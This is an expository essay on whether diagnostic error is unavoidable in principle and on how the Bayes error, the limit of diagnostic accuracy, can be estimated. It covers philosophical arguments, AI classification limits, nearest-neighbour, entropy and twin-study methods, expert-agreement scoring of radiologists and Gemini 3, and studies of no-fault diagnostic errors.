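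Their argument starts from the idea that scientific laws link general properties, such as heat and melting, and treat each object as an example of its kind. This works for ice cubes, which hardly differ in ways that matter, so anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in an oven. It works less well for hurricanes, salt marshes and people, because how the laws of nature affect each one depends on its history and surroundings, and nobody knows in advance which influences will matter. A hurricane interacts with the Gulf Stream and the polar ice cap, for example, and each of those interacts with everything around it. Perfect knowledge of one hurricane would therefore require knowing every law of nature and having a complete description of the world.

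Without such omniscience, the best generalisations about people hold only "characteristically and for the most part". In Gorovitz and MacIntyre's example, 1 person in 1,200 reacts dangerously to the smallpox vaccine. Vaccination is usually harmless, but a doctor who relies on this generalisation will occasionally injure someone. The best possible judgement can therefore be wrong even if the science is complete and the doctor is careful. Gorovitz and MacIntyre call this "necessary fallibility" and conclude that even an "Olympian physician" who knew every general principle of medicine would make errors.

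Gorovitz and MacIntyre anticipate the objection that this is just ignorance, because the doctor lacks facts about the patient's condition and surroundings. They reply that an experimenter in a laboratory controls what can interfere, whereas outside it nobody knows which facts to collect. That is a good reason to think that more general science will not be enough, but it doesn't show that the missing facts can't be found. They accept that natural laws and the person's condition determine how each person responds to the vaccine. If researchers found a blood marker that the 1 in 1,200 had in common, doctors could spare them the injection.

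Diagnostic tests collect facts about an individual, so better tests can supply some of what general science cannot. Gorovitz and MacIntyre's main examples also concern predictions, whereas diagnosis usually concerns the patient's present condition. Forecasting a hurricane's path may require knowledge of half the planet, but a satellite photograph can show that there is a hurricane off Florida today. Necessary fallibility affects diagnosis most when doctors have to infer a disease from outward signs, and much less when they can examine the diseased tissue.

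Gorovitz and MacIntyre add that investigating a patient can itself do harm. This limits which tests are acceptable, and more medical knowledge would not remove that limit unless the tests became harmless.

### Borderline cases

In *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, Minogue (1982) objects that Gorovitz and MacIntyre's theory counterintuitively makes some error a necessary consequence of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Such a theory might apply too broadly. Engineers and cooks also reason from past cases, so if induction alone made error necessary, medicine would be no different from any other trade.

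Gorovitz and MacIntyre could answer that patients do in fact differ from ice cubes, whatever the logic of induction. But the logic of induction shows only that an error is always possible, and a method might never fail even if it could fail on any occasion. We need evidence about patients to conclude that doctors will make errors, and how many.

Minogue bases his own theory on the problem of universals, the question of what makes different things members of one kind. He adopts an answer from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that board games, card games and ball games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances. Some activities are therefore neither clearly games nor clearly something else. Minogue argues that some medical judgements, perhaps many, are borderline in the same way even under the best circumstances. Since medical theory cannot settle these cases, he concludes that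 the medical profession should not be the only judge of what counts as an error, and he recommends legislation.

His theory fits patients who have some of the features of giant cell arteritis, a disease without agreed diagnostic criteria. If the definition does not settle whether such a patient has the disease, no test can. Two doctors who disagree may then both have all the facts right. One of them makes an "error" only when somebody scores their answers against a reference standard, such as a panel's majority vote, that classifies the patient as either having the disease or not.

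### Always some errors, but not always the same ones

Graber and colleagues took up the idea of necessary fallibility in their review *Reducing diagnostic errors in medicine* (2002). They expect no-fault errors, which arise when a disease is silent, presents atypically or mimics another, to decline as science advances and doctors identify new syndromes and detect diseases earlier or more accurately. But they predict that these errors will never disappear, because new diseases emerge, tests are never perfect, patients do not always cooperate, and doctors will sometimes choose the most likely diagnosis when a less likely one is correct.

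New diseases keep causing diagnostic errors without making any disease permanently undiagnosable. When an unknown infection appears, the first doctors to see it will misdiagnose it. Later doctors may have a reliable test for it, but by then another unknown disease may have appeared. Medicine could therefore always be making some errors that are unavoidable at the time, even if every one of them would be avoidable at some later date.

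The imperfection of individual tests is also weaker evidence for unavoidable error than it seems, because several imperfect tests can be nearly perfect together. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the best rule makes 55 errors with one test and about 21 with two. Adding a third, fourth and fifth test of the same quality, each independent of the others, reduces the errors to about 9, 6 and 2. No finite number of these tests brings the errors to zero, but enough of them can bring the number arbitrarily close to it.

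Real tests rarely have independent errors, since several kinds of scan may miss a small tumour for the same reason. Suppose all the tests agree in half of the patients and are independent in the other half. The expected number of errors then never falls below 27.5, however many tests the doctor orders. So whether imperfect tests leave a permanent limit depends on what their errors have in common, and a test that works on a different principle could remove that limit.

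The other two reasons concern particular circumstances. A patient who refuses a biopsy leaves the doctor with less information, but the biopsy might have provided the diagnosis. Choosing the most likely diagnosis guarantees errors only as long as no further finding distinguishes the possible diseases. Together, the reasons make it very likely that diagnostic error will persist, which is enough for a review of medicine's goals, but they do not identify a patient whom no future test could correctly diagnose.

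### Overlap in a dataset

Computer scientists have since made a similar case about AI. Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems, argues in *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025) that some errors come from the data and would occur with any algorithm. A program given only the age, weight and height of dogs can tell a Chihuahua from a Great Dane, but it may confuse an Alaskan malamute with a Doberman, because individual dogs of the two breeds can have the same measurements.

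Gershenson's research group tried to predict which students at Mexico's national university would finish their degrees on time. They had records of more than half a million students from 2008 to 2020 and tested several common algorithms and one of their own. The best was about 80% accurate. Many students had the same grades, age, gender, socioeconomic status and other recorded features, yet some finished on time and others did not.

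The identical records prove that perfect prediction from those features is impossible, but the 80% figure doesn't establish the limit. If an algorithm reliably reaches 80%, the limit is at least 80%, and a better algorithm might reach 85% with the same records. To find the limit, researchers would have to know how many of the remaining errors come from students who can't be distinguished by their records.

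*Beyond Parents?* (2025) compares three methods of predicting university completion, each more flexible than the last. Their predictions were right for 69.3%, 69.8% and 70.0% of students in the test sample. Predicting that nobody would complete university would have been right for 61.6%. When such different methods get almost the same result, they may have extracted nearly everything useful from the data. But *Beyond Parents?* warns that the accuracy of these methods sets no upper bound on what other data or models could achieve.

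Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, give the overlap argument a mathematical form. Gershenson is one of the researchers. They measure the uncertainty about the class of a case with features x by a form of entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H(x) = −Σₖ p(k | x) · log[p(k | x) / ρ(k | x)]

Here p(k | x) is the probability of class k given the features, and ρ is a scaling term. Franco and colleagues choose it so that H equals the error rate of someone who always guesses the most common class:

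ρ(k | x) = p(k | x) · exp(1 − maxⱼ p(j | x))

With this choice, the logarithm equals −(1 − maxⱼ p(j | x)) for every class. The probabilities add up to one, so the whole expression reduces to:

H(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(k | x)

This is the probability that the most likely diagnosis is wrong, and its average over all patients is the Bayes error. The "entropy limit" is therefore another name for the limit of accuracy. Franco and colleagues are right that no classifier can beat this limit, whatever its design and however much data of the same kind it has. But like any Bayes error, the limit is specific to a given set of features.

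An estimate of the limit can also differ from the true limit. Franco and colleagues estimate the probabilities around each case from the classes of its nearest neighbours, so they have to choose the distance within which cases count as neighbours. If one of the features varies continuously and the distance is tiny, no case has neighbours of another class and the estimated limit rises to 100%. If the distance is large enough to include the whole dataset, the estimate falls to the share of the most common class. If 90% of the patients are healthy, the same records could give an estimate of 100% with a tiny distance and 90% with a very large one.

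On most of the real datasets that Franco and colleagues tried, the estimate was close to the accuracy of the best models, but on several the models exceeded it. In one of these datasets, six attributes of a car fully determine its rating, so the true limit is 100%, but the estimate was well below what ordinary models achieved. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases and the difficulty of measuring distance between categories. A hospital that used such an estimate to declare its remaining errors unavoidable could be badly wrong.

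Because different diseases share symptoms, Gershenson infers that overlaps in health data will prevent AI from being free of error, and that human supervision may always be necessary. This holds for an AI system that has only the overlapping data. An MRI scan can distinguish a heart attack from an inflamed heart when symptoms and troponin cannot, just as a photograph would distinguish most malamutes from Dobermans. Gershenson warns that raising accuracy by one percentage point might take 100 times as much data, but that estimate is for adding records of more students, and recording something new about each student might help far more.

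His argument about later events is stronger. A student may lose a job or become pregnant after the first year, and records made before such an event can't include it. Even with unlimited data on earlier students, some forecasts would therefore be wrong. This supports a lasting limit on forecasts but has little bearing on diagnosis.

### What could make a limit permanent

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate achievable with the information available. Extra information never raises it, so as medicine adds tests, it will eventually settle at some level. Some diagnostic error is unavoidable in principle only if that level is above zero. Patients with different conditions can have the same findings in today's records, but this overlap doesn't tell us what the final level will be.

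Rosenthal and Sabuncu, in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, list four sources of error that could limit diagnostic accuracy. Instruments are imprecise, and so are the experts who label the cases AI systems learn from. Models use a finite number of parameters to represent a far more complicated body. Data are scarce, especially on rare diseases, and can go out of date. Finally, some natural processes, such as mutation and quantum events, may be truly random.

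Rosenthal and Sabuncu link these sources to aleatoric uncertainty and the Bayes error, but a model that is too simple or was trained on too few patient records adds avoidable error on top of the Bayes error. Measurement error does contribute to the Bayes error for a given instrument, but a better instrument can reduce it. Rosenthal and Sabuncu recommend better sensors and new kinds of data for this purpose. Only error caused by true randomness could remain after all such improvements.

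They also advise readers to be more sceptical of a medical AI system the closer its reported accuracy is to perfect, because the researchers may have simplified the task or let answers leak into the test. This is sound advice for long-term forecasts, but for diagnosis it depends on the task. A system may almost never miss a displaced fracture of the thigh bone on an X-ray because such fractures are easy to see.

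Randomness mainly limits forecasts, so lost evidence is a better candidate for a permanent limit on diagnosis. Suppose a woman faints at home and recovers within a minute. The cause may have been a dangerous heart rhythm or a harmless drop in blood pressure. If neither leaves a trace, no test invented later can establish which it was. A heart monitor would have shown the cause if she had been wearing one, and one fitted now may catch the next episode. The limit is therefore absolute only for a doctor who has no measurements from the time of the faint.

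Other facts can be measured only by harming the patient unacceptably. A pathologist looking for a tiny tumour could slice and examine an entire brain after death, but not in a living patient. A future scanner might provide the same detail harmlessly. Physics may rule out some such scanners, but someone would have to show that for each disease, and none of these arguments does. The case for permanent limits is therefore strong for forecasts and for past events that left no trace, but unproven for most diseases still present in the body.

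### Inevitability as an excuse

Some doctors think that the argument that some diagnostic error is unavoidable has done harm. In 1912 the physician Richard Cabot wrote that some familiar diagnostic mistakes are avoidable and others "almost inevitable". Robert Berenson, a physician at the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, replied on The Health Care Blog in 2014 that medicine should stop regarding diagnostic errors as inevitable and therefore acceptable, and treat them as failures of quality and safety that it can substantially reduce. The National Academies likewise note that people may regard diagnostic errors as too difficult to address because their causes are complex.

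Berenson cites an estimate that about 12 million US adults a year, or 1 in 20, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care. The estimate includes only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence, so none of these cases can be excused as unavoidable. It is also not evidence that the errors it leaves out were avoidable.

Gorovitz and MacIntyre suggest that medicine fails to learn from errors because of the opposite belief, that every error reveals somebody's ignorance or ineptitude, which leads doctors to avoid recording them. Half a century later, Khan and colleagues report that people still often attribute diagnostic errors to the individual doctor's skill or intellect, which makes doctors especially reluctant to report them. Making errors shameful could do harm, but so could the belief that some are unavoidable, if it makes errors seem acceptable.

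Errors can also be inevitable across many cases even if somebody could have prevented each one. *No Blame No Gain?* (2020), an article on responsibility in medicine, describes this view of active errors, meaning mistakes by staff who work directly with patients. Giving one dose of a drug in hospital can take 80 to 200 steps. If each step independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, something would go wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of doses. Such errors could then be certain to happen every week in a large hospital.

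By contrast, more care would not have prevented any of the 45 false alarms in the one-test example. A hospital that says "some errors are inevitable" could mean either situation, but the doctor has an excuse only for false alarms like these.

*The Ethics of Error in Medicine* (Grossman, Gurley and Wolfe, 2020) argues that a health system which recognises error as a consequence of proper practice must still build systems to minimise it. Gorovitz and MacIntyre would judge doctors by whether a decision was justified when they made it, not by its outcome. They would fault a doctor who ignored an abnormal scan even if the patient turned out to be well, but not one whose patient died after the best possible decision.

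Distinguishing unavoidable errors from those caused by bad practice answers the charge that necessary fallibility excuses bad practice, but only if someone can tell the two apart, and reviewers often cannot. The National Academies report that experts frequently disagree about whether an error occurred, even after an extensive review of the patient's chart. Gorovitz and MacIntyre regarded the extent of necessary fallibility as an empirical question, which doctors could answer only by keeping full records of their wrong diagnoses and failed predictions. They knew of only one profession, British horse-racing correspondents, that published all its predictions and results.

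## How can the limit of diagnostic accuracy be estimated?

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any diagnostician could achieve with the information available. Researchers have to estimate it from indirect evidence, because even complete records of a hospital's wrong diagnoses would show only how often its own doctors erred. They compare patients who resemble each other, average doctors' stated confidence, analyse sequences of past diagnoses, study identical twins or count experts' votes. These methods err in different directions, and some of them measure something other than the Bayes error. We can check them against the earlier example of 1,000 patients who take one test, because we know that its Bayes error is 5.5%.

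### Copying the diagnosis of the most similar patient

Suppose a program diagnoses each patient by finding the most similar earlier patient and copying that patient's diagnosis. This "nearest neighbour" rule is crude, but its error rate, E, reveals something about the Bayes error. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that with two possible diagnoses and an unlimited number of earlier patients:

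(1 − √(1 − 2E)) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ E

If the rule is wrong for 18% of patients, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, so the Bayes error lies between 10% and 18%.

With unlimited records, the neighbour has practically the same findings as the patient and therefore the same probability of disease, p. The copied diagnosis is wrong if one of the two is sick and the other healthy, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 10% for every patient, the rule errs in 18% of cases, while a doctor who calls everyone healthy errs in only 10%. But the rule would also err in 18% of cases if the findings settled the diagnosis for 64% of patients and p were 50% for the other 36%. No method could then have an error rate below 18% across all patients. Because the rule's error rate is the same in both situations, it can only give a range for the lowest achievable error rate.

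In the 1,000-patient example, the "most similar" patient is any other patient with the same test result, and copying that patient's diagnosis is wrong about 8% of the time. The formula then gives a range of 4.2% to 8.0%, which contains the true value.

Real datasets are finite, so the nearest neighbour may not be very similar. Copying its label then causes extra errors, and the estimated Bayes error tends to be too high. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several estimators on simulated data with known Bayes errors. They wanted 95% of the estimates to fall within a band less than five percentage points wide. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall, but meeting this target took at least 1,000 cases of each class, and 2,500 with only four features. In one simulation with 20 features and 1,000 cases per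 class, a version that took a vote among several neighbours gave estimates up to about 10 points too high. Other estimators did better with many features but never met the target.

By this standard, many medical datasets are too small. In the study of 764 temporal artery biopsies, for example, only 177 were positive. Someone also has to decide how to measure the similarity between two patients, such as how many years' difference in age should count as much as a given difference in CRP. The method is best suited to common diseases and a few numerical measurements.

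### Averaging the probabilities of individual patients

Ishida and colleagues skip the comparison of patients and start from each patient's probability of disease. With two possible diagnoses, they average the probability of the less likely one:

Estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × Σ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Suppose five patients have probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05 of having a disease. The best diagnosis for each patient is wrong with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.05, so the average error rate is about 21%.

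If the probabilities are right, 1,000 patients are enough to estimate the Bayes error to within about two percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. The calculation needs no symptoms, scans or names, so a hospital could do it without sharing patients' records. It could also reflect information that is never entered in a database, such as how ill a patient looked, as long as the doctor took it into account.

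The right probabilities are difficult to get, and random errors in them do not cancel out. Suppose a patient's true probability is 50%, but half of doctors would say 30% and the other half 70%. Their answers average 50%, but each contributes 0.3 to the estimate of the Bayes error instead of 0.5, so the estimate is too low.

The same thing happens when researchers use the share of experts who vote for a diagnosis as its probability. If three doctors vote on a case with two equally likely diagnoses, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the case will contribute 25% on average to the error estimate instead of 50%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) that this bias is never upward if each vote is an independent draw from the true probabilities. The bias shrinks quickly with more votes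 when cases are clear, but slowly when their probabilities are close to 50%. For a set of 10,000 everyday photographs with about 50 votes each, they calculate a bias of at most 0.3 percentage points. In 2022, Ishida and colleagues knew of no other large dataset with more than ten votes per case.

Ishida and colleagues offer a correction for cases where the researcher knows which diagnosis is likelier. The researcher counts the share of votes against that diagnosis, even if it exceeds half, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel. But the correction requires reliable knowledge of the likelier diagnosis, which is much of what the researcher is using the method to find out.

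Many programs also state overconfident probabilities, which again makes the Bayes error look too small. A program can be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and still give the wrong Bayes error. In the 1,000-patient example, a program that ignored the test and gave everyone a 10% probability of disease would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% are sick. Averaging its probabilities would give a Bayes error of 10%, almost twice the true figure. Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which ranks cases by stated probability and replaces those probabilities with observed frequencies that never fall as the rank rises. With enough data, this gives the right Bayes error if the program ranked the cases correctly.

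Ishida and colleagues tried a similar approach on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They used the final decisions to convert reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance, and estimated a Bayes error of 7% to 10%, depending on the year. A hospital could do the same by asking doctors how confident they are before each biopsy and comparing their answers with the results. But if the doctors missed useful signs, the estimate would include their avoidable errors.

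### Patients with identical records and different diagnoses

As with Gershenson's students, identical records with different outcomes rule out perfect accuracy. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification*, turn this into a formula. They group the cases with identical features, and in each group count those with the more common diagnosis:

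Limit of accuracy = (1/m) × Σ max(sick, healthy)

The sum runs over the groups, and m is the total number of cases. The 1,000-patient example has two groups, one for each test result, so the limit is (90 + 855)/1,000 = 94.5%.

The formula works well there because each group is large. With few patients per group, it overestimates the limit of accuracy. A patient with a unique record counts as perfectly predictable, since nobody else has the same record and a different diagnosis. If two patients share a record that leaves a 50% chance of disease, they have the same diagnosis half the time, so the average error in such pairs appears to be 25% rather than 50%.

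Jing and colleagues tested common algorithms on the same records used to train them. In one dataset the limit was 80.2%, and two algorithms that can memorise records reached it. In another the limit was 99.98%, and the same two algorithms came within 0.01 percentage points of it, but logistic regression, a simpler method, reached only 62%. The second dataset may be easy for the right algorithm, or it may contain so many distinct records that memorising them is enough. The formula can't be used to determine which explanation is right. Jing and colleagues caution that programs often cannot reach the limit on new cases.

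Short checklists suit this method best. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so 100,000 emergency department patients would give about 100 per pattern on average, though rare patterns would still have only a few. Laboratory values are harder to use because almost no two patients have exactly the same results. Researchers can group the values into ranges, but the estimate then depends on how wide the ranges are, much as Franco and colleagues' estimate depended on the distance they chose.

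### The entropy of medical histories

Another method estimates how well anyone could predict the next item in a sequence. Researchers developed it using the locations of mobile phone users and later applied it to diagnoses. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. An entropy of 3 bits equals the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely options, because 2³ = 8.

Researchers first estimate the entropy, S, of the next item given the earlier ones. They then use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to find Π, the highest share of correct predictions that this entropy allows when there are N possible items:

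S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For example, if a patient's next diagnosis is one of four, with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is about 1.36 bits. Solving the equation for Π gives 70%, which is right, because the best prediction is the most likely diagnosis, and it is correct 70% of the time.

Dahlem, Maniloff and Ratti (2015), in *Predictability Bounds of Electronic Health Records*, applied the method to the diagnostic codes of 516,276 patients, who averaged 31 codes each. When they analysed each patient's history separately, the upper bound on accuracy in predicting the next code averaged 29%. It rose to 90% when they used patterns from the whole population, such as which code tends to follow which.

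Randomly reordering each patient's codes lowered the 90% bound by only one point, while swapping codes between patients lowered it much more. Most of the useful information was therefore in which diseases a patient had, rather than the order doctors recorded them in.

The 29% limit applies to a predictor that has seen only one patient's history and knows nothing about how diseases usually develop. Every doctor knows something about that, so the 29% doesn't limit what a doctor can learn from a history. The 90% is closer to the limit we want, but it may be far too high, because the formula assumes that all the less likely codes are equally likely. Suppose the next code is always one of four equally likely ones, out of the 12,462 in the dataset. The best prediction would be right 25% of the time, but the entropy would be 2 bits and the formula would give a bound of 89%. *The Interplay between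 Error, Total Variation, Alpha-Entropy and Guessing* derives both upper and lower limits, and with 2 bits of entropy the best achievable accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 89%.

Researchers have to estimate the entropy because they cannot observe its true value, as *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains. According to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018), a common estimation method gives values that are too high for short sequences, which makes the bound on accuracy too low. Mistakes in the calculation can also make the bound too high. In *On Predictability of Time Series*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018) found that some researchers had used different logarithm bases for the entropy and the conversion. In the example with four diagnoses, calculating the entropy with natural logarithms and then using the formula above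 would give a bound of 83% instead of the correct 70%.

Even a perfect estimate would only measure how well the next code in a patient's record can be predicted, not how accurately the patient's current disease can be diagnosed. Dahlem and colleagues point out that hospitals' coding is influenced by how the codes affect their payments, and that most of the codes concern acute illnesses. An acute problem such as a broken wrist may be almost impossible to predict from earlier records but very easy to diagnose.

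### Identical twins and prediction from genes

When genes are the only information, an identical twin is in effect a perfect nearest neighbour, because identical twins inherit practically the same genes. If one twin develops a disease and the other does not, a test of their inherited genes alone could not have predicted both outcomes.

Dreyfuss, Levner and colleagues (2012), in *How accurate can genetic predictions be?*, calculate a limit from two numbers, the average risk of a disease, k, and its heritability, the share of the variation between people that genes explain. If r is the risk that a person's genes imply, then:

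Heritability = 1 − average of r(1 − r) / [k(1 − k)]

Heritability would be 100% if genes alone determined who got a disease, because each person's risk, r, would then be 0 or 1. It would be zero if genes made no difference and everyone had the average risk. Many distributions of risk can produce the same heritability, so Dreyfuss and colleagues searched for the ones that would make prediction easiest.

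A twin study had estimated the heritability of type 2 diabetes at 26%, in a population where 13% had the disease. Given those figures, a genetic test with a specificity of 99% could detect at most 36% of future patients. For breast cancer, with a prevalence of 4% and a heritability of 11%, such a test could detect at most 24%. Dreyfuss and colleagues also calculated the maximum AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a test gives a higher risk to a random person who will get the disease than to one who will not. It was 89% for both diseases, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for the genetic tests then available for diabetes.

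The nearest-neighbour formula converts these figures into an error rate. In the diabetes example, about 17% of pairs of identical twins would differ in whether they get the disease, so even a perfect genetic test would be wrong for at least 9% of people. Predicting that nobody will get diabetes would be wrong for 13%. Complete knowledge of everyone's genes could therefore prevent at most about 4 of every 13 errors.

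These limits are probably too high. They are calculated using the distribution of risk most favorable to prediction, and twins also share a womb and usually a home, so some of the similarity that researchers attribute to genes may have other causes. The limits also change with the population. Dreyfuss and colleagues expected the rising lifetime risk of diabetes in the United States to make genetic prediction harder. Information other than genes can raise the limit, but in their example adding physical activity raised the maximum AUC only from 89% to 90%.

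*The hundred person wellness project and Google's baseline study* cites another analysis of identical twins, by Roberts and colleagues, as evidence that sequencing a healthy person's whole genome will have major limitations for predicting disease. None of this limits diagnosis, since a blood sugar test, for example, can detect diabetes in either twin, whatever their genes.

### How often experts agree

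Many medical datasets have no biopsy or long follow-up to settle the diagnosis, so researchers use the majority vote of several experts as the reference standard. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, calculate what score another expert should then expect. If each expert gives the majority answer with probability q, independently of the others, the expected score is simply q. The chance of getting at least r of N cases right follows from the binomial distribution:

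P(score ≥ r) = Σ C(N, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from r to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of N. An expert's chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100 is about 1.6 in 100,000 when agreement is 60%, and over 99% when agreement is 90%. A low score may therefore reflect disagreement about the answers rather than a lack of skill.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this against 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had voted on about a dozen findings to set the reference standard, and three others had read the same images. The three averaged about 95% accuracy when all five had agreed. When the five had split three to two, the three averaged 63%, close to the predicted 60%.

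Disputed cases can also hide a difference between doctors and AI. The table shows how accurately the three radiologists and Google's Gemini 3 detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

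A test of only disputed X-rays would have made Gemini 3 and the radiologists look almost equally good. The F1 score combines the share of true findings detected with the share of reported findings that are true. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 score was just two points below the radiologists' on all 500 X-rays. It was 35 points below on the X-rays where the five agreed, but only six of those showed an enlarged heart, so this gap is less reliable than it looks. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when scores are below 80%.

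They also analysed about 200,000 readings from German breast cancer screening, where two doctors had disagreed in 8% of cases. This evidence for a hidden gap is weaker because there was no extra doctor to test. Instead, they drew one of the existing votes at random and scored it against a reference standard based on those same votes, so it was always counted as correct when the first two doctors agreed.

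Disagreement affects other specialties too. Elangovan and colleagues cite work in dermatology by Stutz and colleagues, who found that ignoring uncertainty in the reference standard made AI look more accurate than it was. For pathology, *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* cites Elsheikh and colleagues (2008), who examined how far pathologists disagreed with one another and with their own earlier readings of thyroid tumours with borderline signs of cancer. When a pathologist changes the diagnosis on a second look at the same slide, the change comes from the pathologist.

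### Why disagreement is not the Bayes error

One way to estimate the Bayes error is to treat the experts' votes as probabilities and average the minority's share across cases, as Ishida and colleagues do. For the 500 chest X-rays, a three-to-two vote would contribute 40% and a four-to-one vote 20%. This would give an apparent Bayes error of about 8% for support devices, 13% for lung opacities (areas that look abnormally white) and 19% for enlarged hearts.

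The 8% figure for support devices shows the problem with this. A pacemaker is either in the patient's chest or not, and it is usually easy to see on an X-ray. Most of the 8% probably comes from radiologists who overlooked a thin tube or disagreed about what counts as a device. A more careful reader or a clearer definition could prevent such errors, so they are not part of the Bayes error for the image.

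Experts can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose five dermatologists look at photographs of 100 moles and unanimously call every one harmless, but biopsies find melanoma in five of the moles. An estimate from their votes would put the Bayes error at zero, although they misdiagnosed 5% of the moles. The true Bayes error could be 5%, or lower if the photographs contain signs of melanoma that none of the dermatologists knows how to recognise.

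A system that learns from biopsies or follow-up can exceed a limit derived from votes. Ishida and colleagues found an example of this with everyday photographs. They estimated the Bayes error from the votes of about 50 people per picture, but an image-recognition model had a lower error rate than the estimate. They suspected that the model had been trained on some of the test pictures, but it also beat the estimate on a new set. They eventually attributed the result to the voters having judged tiny, blurred versions of the pictures, while the official labels were assigned before the pictures were shrunk. The model also had only the tiny versions, so it must have used detail that many voters missed. When Ishida and colleagues scored it against randomly drawn votes instead of the official labels, its error rate was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

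A program's accuracy can exceed the rate of agreement among experts, even when the experts' votes are the reference standard. Elangovan and colleagues write that when agreement is 60%, expected accuracy is likely to be about 60% for both humans and machines. Their formula supports this only for someone who votes the way the experts do. A program that learned to predict the majority's answer could in theory match it every time, even if each expert matched it in only 60% of cases. On the 76 X-rays with the most disagreement about oedema (fluid in the lungs), Gemini 3 agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the three radiologists. This is one result among many, so it may be partly due to chance, but the formula allows for such a result.

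### Which method to use, and for which diseases

The right method depends on what someone wants to predict and from which information.

| Question | Method | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately can a few measurements identify a disease? | Nearest neighbours | Bayes error too high |
| How accurately can a short checklist identify it? | Identical records | Bayes error too low when patterns are rare |
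| How accurate could a diagnosis be with everything the doctor noticed? | Doctors' confidence, calibrated against biopsy or follow-up | Too high if doctors miss signs, too low if the probabilities are noisy |
| How well can anyone predict the next entry in a medical record? | Entropy | Either, though the conversion to accuracy is optimistic |
| How well can genes alone predict a disease? | Identical twins | Bayes error too low |
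| How well should one expert match a panel? | Expert agreement | Not an estimate of the Bayes error |

Very few diseases have a usable estimate of the limit of diagnostic accuracy. The figures for type 2 diabetes and breast cancer are for predicting disease from genes, those from health records are for predicting the next code in the record, and the chest X-ray figures describe how radiologists vote.

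A good estimate for one disease would require thousands of patients with the same kind of information, and a reliable reference standard for all of them. The second requirement is harder to meet, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone they believe to be healthy. If only suspicious cases get a definite diagnosis, the estimate applies only to those cases. Long follow-up can partly make up for the missing tests, but a disease that appears two years later may not have been present at the time of diagnosis.

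## How much of today's diagnostic error is unavoidable?

Statistical methods give a usable limit of accuracy for very few diseases. Researchers have more often collected diagnoses that went wrong and looked for the causes. They have found errors that nobody seems to have caused, but they can't say reliably how common these are. This is mainly because a reviewer who knows how a case ended struggles to judge what the doctor could have known.

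### Seven cases out of 100

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) covers 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who treat adults without surgery. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved an injury, and 33 of these patients died. The researchers read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could.

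Researchers sorted the causes of diagnostic error into three categories. No-fault causes include a silent or atypical disease and misleading information from the patient. System-related causes include poor communication and inefficient procedures. Cognitive causes are errors in the doctor's thinking. The most common of these was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Lack of medical knowledge was rarely the cause.

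Seven of the 100 cases had only no-fault causes. System-related factors contributed to 65 cases and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 of the other 93 had both. Some of the 93 probably had a no-fault cause as well, but the 548 factors the researchers counted were all system-related or cognitive, so the count doesn't show how often the disease was also silent or atypical.

A flaw in a patient's care may not have caused the wrong diagnosis. A doctor might stop thinking too early about a patient whose heart attack has produced no typical symptoms. The case would count as having a cognitive cause, even though a perfect doctor might have missed the heart attack too. The 93 cases averaged 5.9 flaws each, but to interpret that figure we would need to know how many flaws a similar search would find in the care of patients who were diagnosed correctly. The count of seven faultless cases could also be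 too high, since a case would look faultless if nobody recorded or admitted the mistake.

Even if every one of these cases were classified correctly, they would not give a rate for patients in general. Autopsies cover only people who died, and doctors may be more likely to report a lost test result than a disease that nobody could have recognised. We also don't know how many patients the 100 errors came from. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 3% to 14% because of chance alone.

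### What the published error rates include

Most published rates of diagnostic error leave out unavoidable errors. To work out how common those are, researchers would need to know the rate of all diagnostic errors and then subtract the avoidable ones.

*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimates that 1 in 20 US adults experience an outpatient diagnostic error each year. It combines three earlier studies. Two used computer searches, one for unusual return visits after a primary care appointment and the other for possible signs of bowel cancer that nobody had followed up. The third examined consecutive cases of lung cancer. Reviewers then read the charts and counted only missed opportunities to diagnose the patient.

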